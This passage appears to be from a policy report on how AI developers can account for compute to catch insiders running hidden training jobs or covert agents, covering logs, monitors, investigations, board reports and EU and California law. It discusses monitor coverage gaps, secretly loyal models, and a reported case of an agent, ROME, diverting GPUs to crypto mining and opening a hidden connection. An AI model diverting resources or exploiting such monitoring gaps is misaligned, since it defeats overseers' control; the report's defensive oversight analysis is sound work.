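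If the example developer's use normally varies by two percentage points from month to month, as assumed earlier for failed work, covert inference could use 10,000 chips without attracting attention. That is enough for 200,000 agents on the smaller model or 20,000 on the larger one. Covert inference would start to stand out in the monthly totals only above that level, and even then a busy month for customers could plausibly explain the increase.

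Far fewer agents than that can now do remarkable work. The 10,000 or so OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem solved it in 88 hours, Live Science reported in September 2026. At the speeds in the table, the agents would have used 44,000 GPU-hours on the smaller model or 440,000 on the larger one. The second figure is about 0.12% of the example developer's month and would cost roughly $570,000 to $700,000 to rent. (OpenAI's agents may have run at quite different speeds, so this is only a guide to the scale.)

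Mathematics suits agents unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is right. Nobody can check a plan for taking over a government that way before trying it. Hacking is closer to mathematics, since an agent can usually check whether it has gained access.

### Records of who used which model

A log of model use can reveal misuse that compute totals miss. Dean and Larsen's proposed log already covers internal inference, but it should also record which safeguards were switched on to help catch an insider.

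User identity helps because 1,000 agents are a lot for one person, even if they are very few for the company. Suppose the example developer's 5,000 employees share 5,000 chips for their agents. At the DeepSeek speed, that is enough for 100,000 agents at once, or 20 per employee. Someone running 1,000 would be using 50 times the average and producing about 130 billion tokens a month. Some honest researchers will also be heavy users, so a checker gets little more than a list of people to ask, and even less if the agents run under a shared login.

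Knowing the model version narrows the search further. If the company serves its newest unreleased model on a separate cluster of 2,000 chips, those same 50 chips are 2.5% of the cluster instead of 0.01% of the fleet. The checker can also work out how many chips the logged tokens should have needed and compare that with the number that were busy. A gap would suggest that someone had deleted requests from the log or sent requests that bypassed it.

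Model versions without safeguards deserve the closest attention. Developers keep some models that don't refuse dangerous requests, partly because safety researchers need them. Anthropic's four incidents all involved models running without the cyber safeguards of its released products, which the company describes as standard for such tests. Forethought recommends security that would prevent even senior executives from gaining unauthorised access to these models. Relatively few people should need them, so a company could have someone outside the research team review every session, which would be impractical for ordinary coding agents.

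Of these records, only transcripts show what somebody was trying to do. They also let a company search past activity for something it didn't know to look for at the time. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its incidents. In August 2026, it found a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found nothing else as serious.

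A company that deleted transcripts after three months would have lost the transcripts of the January incident. The missed set also shows that a search can only cover transcripts the searchers know about. An auditor therefore needs a list of everywhere the company stores transcripts, similar to the list of chips.

The reviewer can be a weak point too. If someone had given Claude a secret loyalty, a copy of Claude might be a poor judge of transcripts that served that loyalty. Having another company's model also review at least a sample of the transcripts would be a sensible precaution.

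Rein (2026) notes in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. Rein argues that companies should treat the systems that record this evidence as critical to security and protect them. Rein is worried about AI agents tampering with the evidence, but companies need the same protection against a person with an administrator's password.

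Models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This probably matters less for catching a human insider than for catching a misbehaving model, because the insider's instructions and the agent's actions should still be in the transcript. But an insider could divide the work into innocent-looking requests, and a reviewer would then have to read many of them together to notice the misuse.

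### How well developers watch their own agents

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how it oversees its internal agents. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes two systems. One checks agents' actions in advance and can block or change them. In August it blocked roughly one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. The other reviews completed actions. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and a person reviews the 50 or so with the highest priority.

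So a person sees about one in every 2,000 flagged transcripts. That may be reasonable if the ranking is good and most flags are trivial, but the figures don't show whether it is. A useful test would be to plant realistic examples of insider misuse and count how many reach the 50 transcripts a person sees, rather than how many get flagged, because a later filter could discard flagged examples.

A monitor's usefulness depends as much on what it checks for as on how much activity it covers. A misalignment monitor checks whether an agent is doing something its developers wouldn't want, so it may not flag an agent that faithfully carries out an executive's orders. The agent might still trigger an alert for hacking or accessing sensitive files, but the user's request would be a good excuse unless the monitor also checks whether the user had approval.

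Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of that claim, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the safeguards. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

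The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, though it made no redactions. They were also asking about misaligned models, not dishonest executives. Still, their judgement weakens the hope that monitoring will make up for what compute accounts miss. If the main reassurance is that the models have limited abilities, it will weaken as the models improve, and insiders get access to the improved models first.

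In some of the gaps, no monitor was running, so misuse would not have required defeating one. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, lists a heading from the August report about a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the same document, Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content.

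OpenAI's coverage has been incomplete too. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in July and August by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitor's instructions, and one of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' work the monitor covered. *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026) reports their estimates as 75% to 94% of agent traffic from the strongest models, and 99.2% for OpenAI's internal coding agents. These are the shares eligible for monitoring, which are not quite the same as the shares actually monitored.

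Even monitoring 94% of traffic can leave a large workload unmonitored. If the example developer's staff agents use 5,000 chips, the remaining 6% of their traffic is equivalent to 300 chips, enough for six groups of 1,000 agents. A developer should therefore report unmonitored traffic in tokens as well as percentages, and name the people responsible for it.

### Would a serious attempt be large enough to see?

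Someone could object that 1,000 agents are too few to seize a country. A real attempt might take months or years of designing weapons, running companies, influencing millions of people and staying ahead of defenders who would also have AI. On this view, small-scale misuse may be harmful, but misuse that threatens a government would need so much inference that it would be visible in the accounts.

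The objection holds for some plans. In Forethought's most extreme scenario, one person controls millions of superintelligent systems. Running a million agents would take 10% of the example developer's chips with the smaller model and all of them with the larger one. Engineers and customers would notice the shortage well before an auditor would.

But other routes that Forethought describes seem to need much less compute, such as hacking into military robots that a state has already deployed, or finding weaknesses in a constitution. Forethought points out that past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The number of people an attempt affects is also a poor guide to how much compute it needs. Writing a different 1,000-token message to each of 100 million people takes 100 billion tokens, which the 50 chips in the first row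 of the table could produce in about 23 days. Holding long conversations with all of them would take much more compute.

Companies also expect small groups to become far more productive in legitimate work. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. At the upper end, each person directs the work of 1,000. In the same scenario, Anthropic warns of authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation campaigns.

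The objection also gets weaker with time, because a fixed share of a fleet can do more work as chips and models improve. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a human-level system, if AI needs no more computation than a human brain. That estimate may well be too high, but if it is right, 0.01% of the project's capacity could run 100,000 to 1 million copies. An attempt could therefore be very large by today's standards and still use too small a share of the computation to be found in the totals.

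A longer job isn't much easier to see in those totals either. Over six months, 1,000 agents on the smaller model would use 216,000 GPU-hours, but their share would not exceed 0.01% in any month. The person's own record would grow to nearly 800 billion tokens. The best case for the objection is therefore that a long campaign gives more people a chance to notice something and leaves more transcripts to search. Both depend on the company keeping usage records that the insider can't edit.

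### Work outside the internal service

An insider might use a customer account instead of an employee's login. The computing time would then be recorded as customer usage, which nobody expects to match an approved internal project. Billing records are a better check. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens in the earlier example would cost $1.3 million a month, so either somebody paid that bill or the company gave the usage away. Finance staff can list the accounts that received free usage. The list should also include accounts with early access to a model or weaker safeguards, and name who approved each exception.

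Work under zero data retention is harder to check because it leaves no transcripts. The company can still count the tokens and record the user and model, which would show if one executive were sending billions of tokens through a route exempt from retention. For internal work, it could keep encrypted transcripts and require two people from outside the requester's team to decrypt them. This would protect ordinary confidences while keeping the transcripts available for an investigation.

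The worst case is a copy of the weights running somewhere else. The developer's chip list, usage log and monitors would not record it. Getting the chips would be easy, since 50 cost about $47,000 to $58,000 a month at the earlier rental prices. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that all the best-funded frontier developers together probably used under half. A small cluster running the copy could be almost anywhere in the remaining compute.

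Once the stolen copy is running elsewhere, compute accounting at the developer can't detect it, so the company has to catch the copying itself. The useful records show who can read the weights, who has read them, and how much data has left the company. The cloud company that rents out the 50 chips might know its customer's name, but it would have little reason to question such a small order. The insider is still limited, because a stolen copy falls behind as the company trains better models, and each new theft is another chance to get caught.

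## Investigating a discrepancy and reporting it to the board

The checks described so far flag anomalies such as a job with no approval, a chip that draws power while recorded as idle, or a researcher running 50 times the usual number of agents. At a large developer, most of these alerts will have an ordinary explanation. The developer needs a procedure for finding the few that matter and reporting them to people the suspect can't overrule.

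### How many alerts to expect

Suppose the developer tests 20,000 jobs in a month with a method that wrongly flags 1% of innocent jobs. Even if nobody is hiding anything, it gets:

20,000 × 0.01 = 200 alerts

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it gets 20 false alarms. If each takes a day to resolve, resolving them would take about ten people working full-time at the higher rate and one at the lower rate.

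The false-alarm rate also affects how seriously staff take an alert. Suppose one of the 20,000 jobs is hidden and the test has a 90% chance of flagging it. At a 1% false-alarm rate, any alert has about a 1 in 220 chance of being the hidden job. At 0.1%, the chance is about 1 in 23. Investigators who have closed 200 innocent cases will probably be careless with the next one. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the test less sensitive, but it will then miss more hidden jobs.

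Exempting small jobs from testing reduces the number of false alarms to investigate. On the Japanese cluster described earlier, 77% of jobs ran on a single server. If the example developer had the same mix and tested only the other 23% of its jobs, it would get 46 false alarms instead of 200. It would still test the 10²³ FLOP fine-tune, which would take almost a year on one eight-chip server. Much smaller fine-tunes would go untested, so the exemption shouldn't cover jobs that load the strongest model, or people whose small jobs add up to a large one.

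The developer can also test each job three times and investigate only if at least two tests raise an alarm. The 1% false-alarm rate then falls to about 0.03%:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That comes to six false alerts from 20,000 jobs, and the chance of catching the hidden job rises from 90% to 97%. Both figures assume that the tests make independent errors, which is optimistic. A harmless but unusual program that sets off the test once will probably do so every time. If such programs cause 20 of the original 200 alerts, repeating the test won't remove those 20. The developer could keep a list of programs known to be harmless, but the team that runs a program shouldn't be able to add it to the list.

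### From an alert to a finding

Suppose nobody shut the account for project R-204, the fine-tuning project from the earlier example. Two weeks after the project closed, the daily comparison of jobs with approvals finds a new job of 12,000 GPU-hours under its code. The job fits within the 13,760 GPU-hours left in the budget, so only the expired approval gives it away. An investigator from outside the project's chain of command would then take these steps:

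1. Preserve the records before contacting the team. The investigator copies the scheduler log, the approvals register, chip readings, network logs and saved weights, and suspends automatic deletion. Speed matters, because some of these records soon expire.
2. Identify the owner. The log names one of the project's three engineers. The investigator checks whether he was working at the time and whether an AI agent or another person could have used his key.
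3. Compare the job with its approval. The register allowed the project to load model M and save new versions in one folder. This job loaded M but saved the result somewhere else.
4. Inspect the code and outputs. The investigator compares the script and dataset with those the project used before, looks at who changed them and when, and tests the new weights.
5. Interview the staff separately, with the documents already in hand. The investigator should also talk to people with no stake in the job, such as an engineer whose own work had to wait for those chips.
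6. Close the case or escalate it. To close it, the investigator records the cause and the evidence, and a second person agrees.

If the job is still running and could copy the strongest model's weights out of the company, the developer should stop it before doing anything else. Otherwise, it may be worth letting the job run for the hour or so it takes to copy the records, since stopping it would alert the job's owner.

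To help with the fourth step, Forethought recommends that the developer calculate a hash of each model's weights immediately after training and store it in several safe places. If the weights in use later produce a different hash, somebody has changed them. A matching hash doesn't rule out tampering during training, because an insider could have added a loyalty before the developer calculated the hash.

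Interviews are inexpensive and need no new technology. Baker and colleagues treat them as a separate layer of verification, since inconsistent answers may reveal a violation. They work less well when the people involved in a violation lie convincingly. They are probably most useful when a discrepancy has an innocent explanation, which a short conversation can often establish.

The investigator should go straight to the board, without completing all six steps, if somebody has altered records, if copies of the strongest model are missing, or if the evidence points to a senior executive or the investigator's own managers.

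### How hidden jobs have come to light

Public cases of hidden jobs on shared computers mostly involve cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing long calculations.

In the case closest to an AI developer's situation, an AI agent caused the suspicious activity. *Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes the training of the agent, called ROME. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs with no clear pattern in time. The team then matched the firewall's timestamps with system readings and training records, and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using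 tools and running code. The agent had diverted GPUs to mining and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer without being prompted to do either. Axios reported the case in March 2026 in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*, and received no immediate comment from Alibaba or the team.

Network security found the mining, which might well not have shown up in compute accounts. The GPUs were already assigned to training, so the hours the agent used for mining would probably have been counted as approved work and left no residual.

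A network alarm also exposed scientists at Russia's nuclear centre in Sarov, whom officials accused of trying to mine Bitcoin on a supercomputer that was supposed to stay offline. Morris reported in *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), partly citing the BBC, that connecting the machine to the internet alerted the security department.

At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, the first sign of unlawful cryptocurrency mining was a serious impairment of the computer systems. According to the Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020), a contractor with legitimate access earned about A$9,400 from the mining, which cost the agency at least A$76,000 in computing. He started work in January 2018 and police searched his home in March, so the mining didn't last long.

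Accounting exposed a case of suspected cryptocurrency mining at the Florida Department of Citrus, which regulates the state's citrus industry. An audit of purchasing cards showed that the IT manager had spent more than $22,000 in six months on purchases that included 24 GPUs. The inspector general also noticed that utility bills had risen by 41%, or nearly $825. The Florida Department of Law Enforcement's *Department of Citrus manager arrested on grand theft related to virtual currency* adds that its agents then traced the manager's activity to a group of miners. The check probably worked because the manager ran the agency's computers but didn't audit its card purchases.

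In another case, Charles Parks took more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud companies in 2021, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York). When the companies asked about questionable usage and unpaid bills, Parks put them off with lies. He told one of them that he was building an online training company for 10,000 simultaneous students, but neither the company nor the students existed. Parks was a customer, but an insider could lie in the same way when asked about an unusual job.

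It isn't clear how two cases of cryptocurrency mining on university computers were first detected. The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation* reports that someone mined dogecoin on Harvard's Odyssey research cluster for a contest and permanently lost access to the university's research computing. In March 2014, the US National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General described a researcher who had used over $150,000 of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000.

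Compute or financial records clearly raised the first alarm in only one of the five cases where its source is known, or two if the cloud companies' queries count. This sample is small and leaves out anyone who was never caught. It probably also overstates how well network alarms would detect a secret training run, because miners have to communicate with the outside world to get paid, whereas an insider can fine-tune a model entirely within the company's network. The sums are still relevant, since the researcher's $150,000 is more than it would cost to rent the compute for the example 10²³ FLOP fine-tune.

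### Telling a mistake from concealment

An unexplained job may result from a bookkeeping error rather than deliberate concealment. The table lists evidence that can help to distinguish the two.

| Evidence | More likely an error | More likely concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Other jobs | The same fault affects many teams' jobs | Only this person's jobs have it |
| Independent records | Invoices and power readings fit the corrected entry | Records disagree, and the gaps favour the owner |
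| Changes to the log | A dated correction sits beside the original entry | Someone deleted the entry or backdated an approval |
| Access | The owner used a normal login and route | The owner used a colleague's key or an indirect route |
| Explanation | Code, data and colleagues support it | It changes, or nobody else can confirm it |
| Output | The result is where the project keeps its work | The weights are missing or in a private location |

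An innocent explanation for R-204 might be that a reviewer asked for a repeat of the experiment and the engineer forgot that the project had closed. If so, investigators would find the reviewer's message and see that the run used the old dataset. They might also find that other engineers had made the same mistake with other closed projects. A new dataset, no request from a reviewer and missing weights would look much worse.

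None of these signs is enough on its own. The researcher in the National Science Foundation case claimed to be running tests, which people with supercomputer access often do. But neither university had authorised any tests, and both noted that he had connected remotely and may have tried to conceal his activities, for example by accessing one machine through a mirror site in Europe. The indirect route might have had an innocent purpose, but combined with the lack of authorisation, it makes an honest mistake hard to believe.

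Investigators should check the explanation a workload's owner gives against evidence the owner doesn't control. A cloud company could have asked Parks for the names of a few students. Within an AI developer, investigators could similarly ask a model's intended user whether they were expecting it.

ROME shows that a job's named owner may know nothing about it. An investigator who considered only a careless or dishonest engineer in that case would have reached the wrong conclusion. If an agent started the job, the inquiry has to establish what the agent's instructions were and who could have changed them.

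### What the board should receive

A board can work from a short report that always has the same headings, since it can't review thousands of jobs. The example below uses the earlier month at the developer with 500,000 chips. The figures in the last four rows are invented.

| Item | Example entry | Question for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 360 million GPU-hours | Did suppliers confirm the chip list? |
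| Residual | 21.6 million, range 19.8–23.4 million; about 130 million over six months | How large a run could this hold? |
| Largest unexplained jobs | The ten largest, plus any that loaded the strongest model | Who owned them, and who has looked? |
| Overridden approvals | Three, with names and reasons | Did whoever overruled the decision also want the job? |
| Emergency exceptions | Eleven, two still without later approval | Is one person using most of them? |
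| Unresolved cases | Four, the oldest open for 47 days | What evidence is missing, and who is withholding it? |

The report should give the residual as a range because its components are estimates. The range here is the central figure plus or minus twice the typical random error of 0.9 million GPU-hours assumed earlier. Its upper end would be enough for a run of about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the six-month total would be enough for one of 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The report should include these run sizes, since few directors will know how large a run 21.6 million GPU-hours allows.

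Overrides and exceptions should have their own rows because they are legitimate ways around the rules. Parks, for example, talked the cloud companies into giving him higher limits and other privileges. A developer needs some way to start urgent work, such as fixing a model that is misbehaving in public, but each exception should expire within a few days unless the usual approver confirms it.

A board committee should get the report every month, soon after the accounts close, and the full board should discuss it every quarter. Escalated cases should reach the committee within a day. The head of the team that reconciles the accounts should prepare and sign the report. Executives can add comments, but they shouldn't be able to edit the report or see it before the committee does.

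### Who must not control the accounts

Anyone who can start or approve a large job may have a reason to hide one, so they shouldn't control the record of those jobs. This rules out the head of research, the head of infrastructure and the chief executive. Below them, different people should submit jobs, approve projects, keep the log and investigate discrepancies. The committee should hire the head of the accounts team and set that person's pay, and only the committee should be able to dismiss them.

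Forethought recommends dividing AI development among different teams, and keeping separate human teams in charge of different stages even after AI can do all the work, so that security holds against even the most senior insiders. The accounts need the same separation, because if one set of AI agents both runs the jobs and reconciles them, whoever directs those agents controls both records. Forethought also suggests requiring more than one person's permission for the most sensitive actions, such as opening a model without safeguards.

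*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes two bodies to oversee AI that a company uses internally. An Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each model before other staff could use it, put the access limits in place and write a report. An independent Internal Deployment Overseeing Board would read the report and decide whether to allow internal use, who could use the model and for what. Its members could be outside experts whom the company appoints or, for models that affect national security, officials from selected government agencies.

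The overseeing board could review usage every day, audit who has access, order outside assessments and receive concerns directly from staff. It would have dashboards that flag unusual activity and complete records that an outside expert could check later. Stix and colleagues also want basic security that prevents any employee from running a large fine-tuning job unmonitored.

The proposal is mostly about access to models. It complements compute accounts well because misuse of an existing model barely shows in the compute totals. If the overseeing board also received the monthly compute report, it could compare who was using a restricted model with how busy that model's chips were.

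Stix and colleagues call their framework a first prototype and concede that an outside board is fallible, because others may have the authority to overrule or disband it. They cite OpenAI's previous board, which dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023; he returned within days.

### If an executive tries to suppress the report

A chief executive who was hiding a computing job would have reason to delay the report, have someone rewrite it or replace the person who prepares it. The company can make each of these harder.

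The team can automatically send the same report to the committee's members, the overseeing board and an outside auditor, with a hash to show that their copies match. A missing report should count as an alert. These measures make it hard for an executive to stop the report quietly, because too many people are expecting it. They don't help if someone falsified the data before the team wrote the report, because every recipient would get the same false figures.

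Giving auditors direct access deals with that problem better. Forethought wants independent auditors to have enough access to verify that the information a company shares is accurate and that any redactions are appropriate. For compute, they would need to read the original logs, get invoices straight from suppliers and choose which jobs to re-run, without asking an executive each time. The executive could still cut off their access, but the auditors would know at once and could tell the board.

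Forethought describes whistleblower protection as a failsafe in case other kinds of transparency fail. Staff need protection from retaliation and a secure way to reach the board. Whistleblowing may be the only remedy if the executive has corrupted both the accounts and the audit, but it works only if someone on staff knows that something is wrong. Forethought also suggests configuring AI systems to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. If AI agents are doing the work, these alerts could partly replace human witnesses, but a secretly loyal model wouldn't send them.

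The board can test this process in advance. Forethought recommends having a team try to access models that lack safeguards and insert secret loyalties under realistic conditions. During such an exercise, the team could run a harmless hidden job and tell only the committee's chair. If the job didn't appear in the next monthly report, the committee would know the process had failed and could find out where.

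These measures make it difficult to suppress a discrepancy quietly, but they can't stop an executive who is willing to defy the board openly and has the power to win. A chief executive with most of the shareholders' votes could replace the directors, dismiss the auditor and shut down the overseeing board. Forethought names government oversight as one safeguard that such a leader couldn't remove alone.

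## What governments already require developers to report

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. These laws mostly require reports about particular models and incidents. They don't require a developer to explain what all its chips were doing.

### The US rules of 2023 and 2024

For a short time, the United States had a federal rule that covered hardware as well as models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to describe the training, who held the weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model performed in safety tests.

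The order also applied to anyone with a computing cluster in one data centre that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power. The order required ongoing reports but set no penalty of its own.

Reaching 10²⁰ operations a second takes 100,000 H100s at the peak speed of 10¹⁵ assumed earlier, or about 50,000 at 8-bit precision. The example developer could have divided its 500,000 chips among 13 sites without having to report any of them as a large cluster. Each site could still have supplied about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month.

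In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly. Companies above either threshold would have reported what they had done and what they planned to do in the next six months. For seven quarters after that, a company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that. These confirmations might have helped against a large hidden job, because an executive would have had to make a false statement to conceal it rather than just stay silent.

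An earlier proposal, from January 2024, would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to tell the department when they knew that one was training a large model that could help with malicious hacking. According to *Compute Monitoring*, these reports would have included the customer's name, address, source of payment and IP addresses. The proposal wouldn't have required Microsoft to report on OpenAI, or Amazon on Anthropic, because both developers are American.

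President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finalised either proposal. That left no order for the quarterly reports to carry out. The cloud proposal kept part of its basis, an order from the first Trump administration, but remained a proposal. The cluster reports are probably the bigger loss for compute accounting, since they would have given the government its own partial list of chips to compare with a developer's.

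### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The example developer could reach that figure in a month with 1.9% of its chips. A developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks. As *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains, the developer may still argue that its model poses no such risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, for example because of its benchmark results or its reach in the EU market, and it can change the threshold.

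The Act also requires developers to document how they trained a general-purpose model, including the compute, time and energy used, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The example fine-tune also takes 10²³ FLOP, but the threshold applies to a model's total training compute, not to each job.

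The total should include everything done to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the guidelines explain how developers can estimate it. The guidelines offer two methods, one based on chip-hours and the other on parameters and training tokens. These methods match the calculations used earlier to estimate the size of a hidden job.

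The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. That is precise enough to decide whether a model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, but far too loose to find a hidden job. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 30% is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough compute for 900 of the example fine-tunes.

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission used its new powers that same month, sending requests for information to more than 30 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a Chinese legal commentary, *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). The first requests focused on systemic risk, after several models had broken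 into outside systems over the summer. Such a request could cover how a developer had divided its compute, but only if an official thought to include the question.

### Whether the Act covers unreleased models

An insider's secret model would probably never go on sale, so it matters whether the Act covers models that stay inside the company. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an article in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the Act may cover them. The July break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, prompted the article. OpenAI says that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

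*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) outlines how the EU AI Act could apply to internal use. The Act covers AI systems once they are "put into service", which includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. Its rules for models refer only to placing a model on the market. But recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company that gives its staff a coding agent based on an unreleased model has therefore arguably put the agent into service and placed the model on the market.

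The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this exemption shouldn't cover using a model to speed up the development of commercial ones. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identifies four ways the Act could apply to internal models and tests them against the main objections.

By contrast, the law firm Quinn Emanuel states that a model used solely for research, development or prototyping before it reaches the market isn't a general-purpose AI model under the Act. The commentary in Huxiu agrees that the definitions exclude unreleased models and calls this a structural gap, but acknowledges some room for interpretation.

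Both sides can cite Recital 97. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But it also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

The broader reading seems much stronger for a very large model that thousands of staff already use every day than for a secret fine-tune with one user. Whoever made the fine-tune would call it a research prototype, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that nobody has tested where the boundary lies.

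Even if the Act covers an internal model, the AI Office learns less about it than about a model on the market. Many of the details are in the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act. Kwon and Casper point out that the code requires a detailed report on a model's capabilities when the developer places it on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get a general description of the developer's safety procedures and reports of any serious incidents.

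### California's reports on internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Its strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

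A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by its own people and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it makes of that risk, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

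These summaries are the closest thing in the law to a report on how a developer uses its AI internally, but they have serious limits for catching an insider. They summarise assessments, so they would leave out any job the risk team didn't know about. SB 53 also uses compute to decide which developers it covers but doesn't require them to report a compute figure, so an official reading the summaries would have no totals to compare.

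The law's definition of catastrophic risk is also a poor fit for an attempt to seize power. It covers only the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight. An executive who personally directs a few hundred hacking agents is arguably overseeing them, so their attacks might not meet the last of these conditions.

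Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised changes to a model's weights count as an incident only if they result in death or injury. If someone secretly made the company's best model loyal to themselves, this part of the definition would not apply until the model had hurt someone. Another part covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but a secretly loyal model that is still waiting for instructions may not have done that yet.

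The whistleblower rules may be more useful. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and it must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This gives safety staff a legally required route to the board that can bypass the chief executive.

However, these rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who can't get enough chips or an accountant who finds an odd invoice probably doesn't qualify, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation.

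The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The example developer spends about $500 million a month on compute, so the maximum fine would equal roughly 90 minutes of that spending.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November review from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, considers how California should implement SB 53. It describes a law under which companies are trusted to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while government bodies verify what they say. It defends the law as a critical first step that will produce evidence for later policy, but says California needs stronger ways to evaluate models and must make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

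Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism in SB 53 for checking whether a company's summaries are accurate. The text of the law supports their finding. It bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk but doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services power to inspect logs, visit data centres or demand the assessments behind a summary.

California has started to fill this gap with two recently signed laws, described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The announcement also recommends making outside oversight mandatory. *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that the governor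 planned an executive order for the second week of December to help agencies prepare.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must also recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider whether outsiders can verify whether the law covers a company. Coverage depends on how much compute the company used, so this is a question of compute accounting.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

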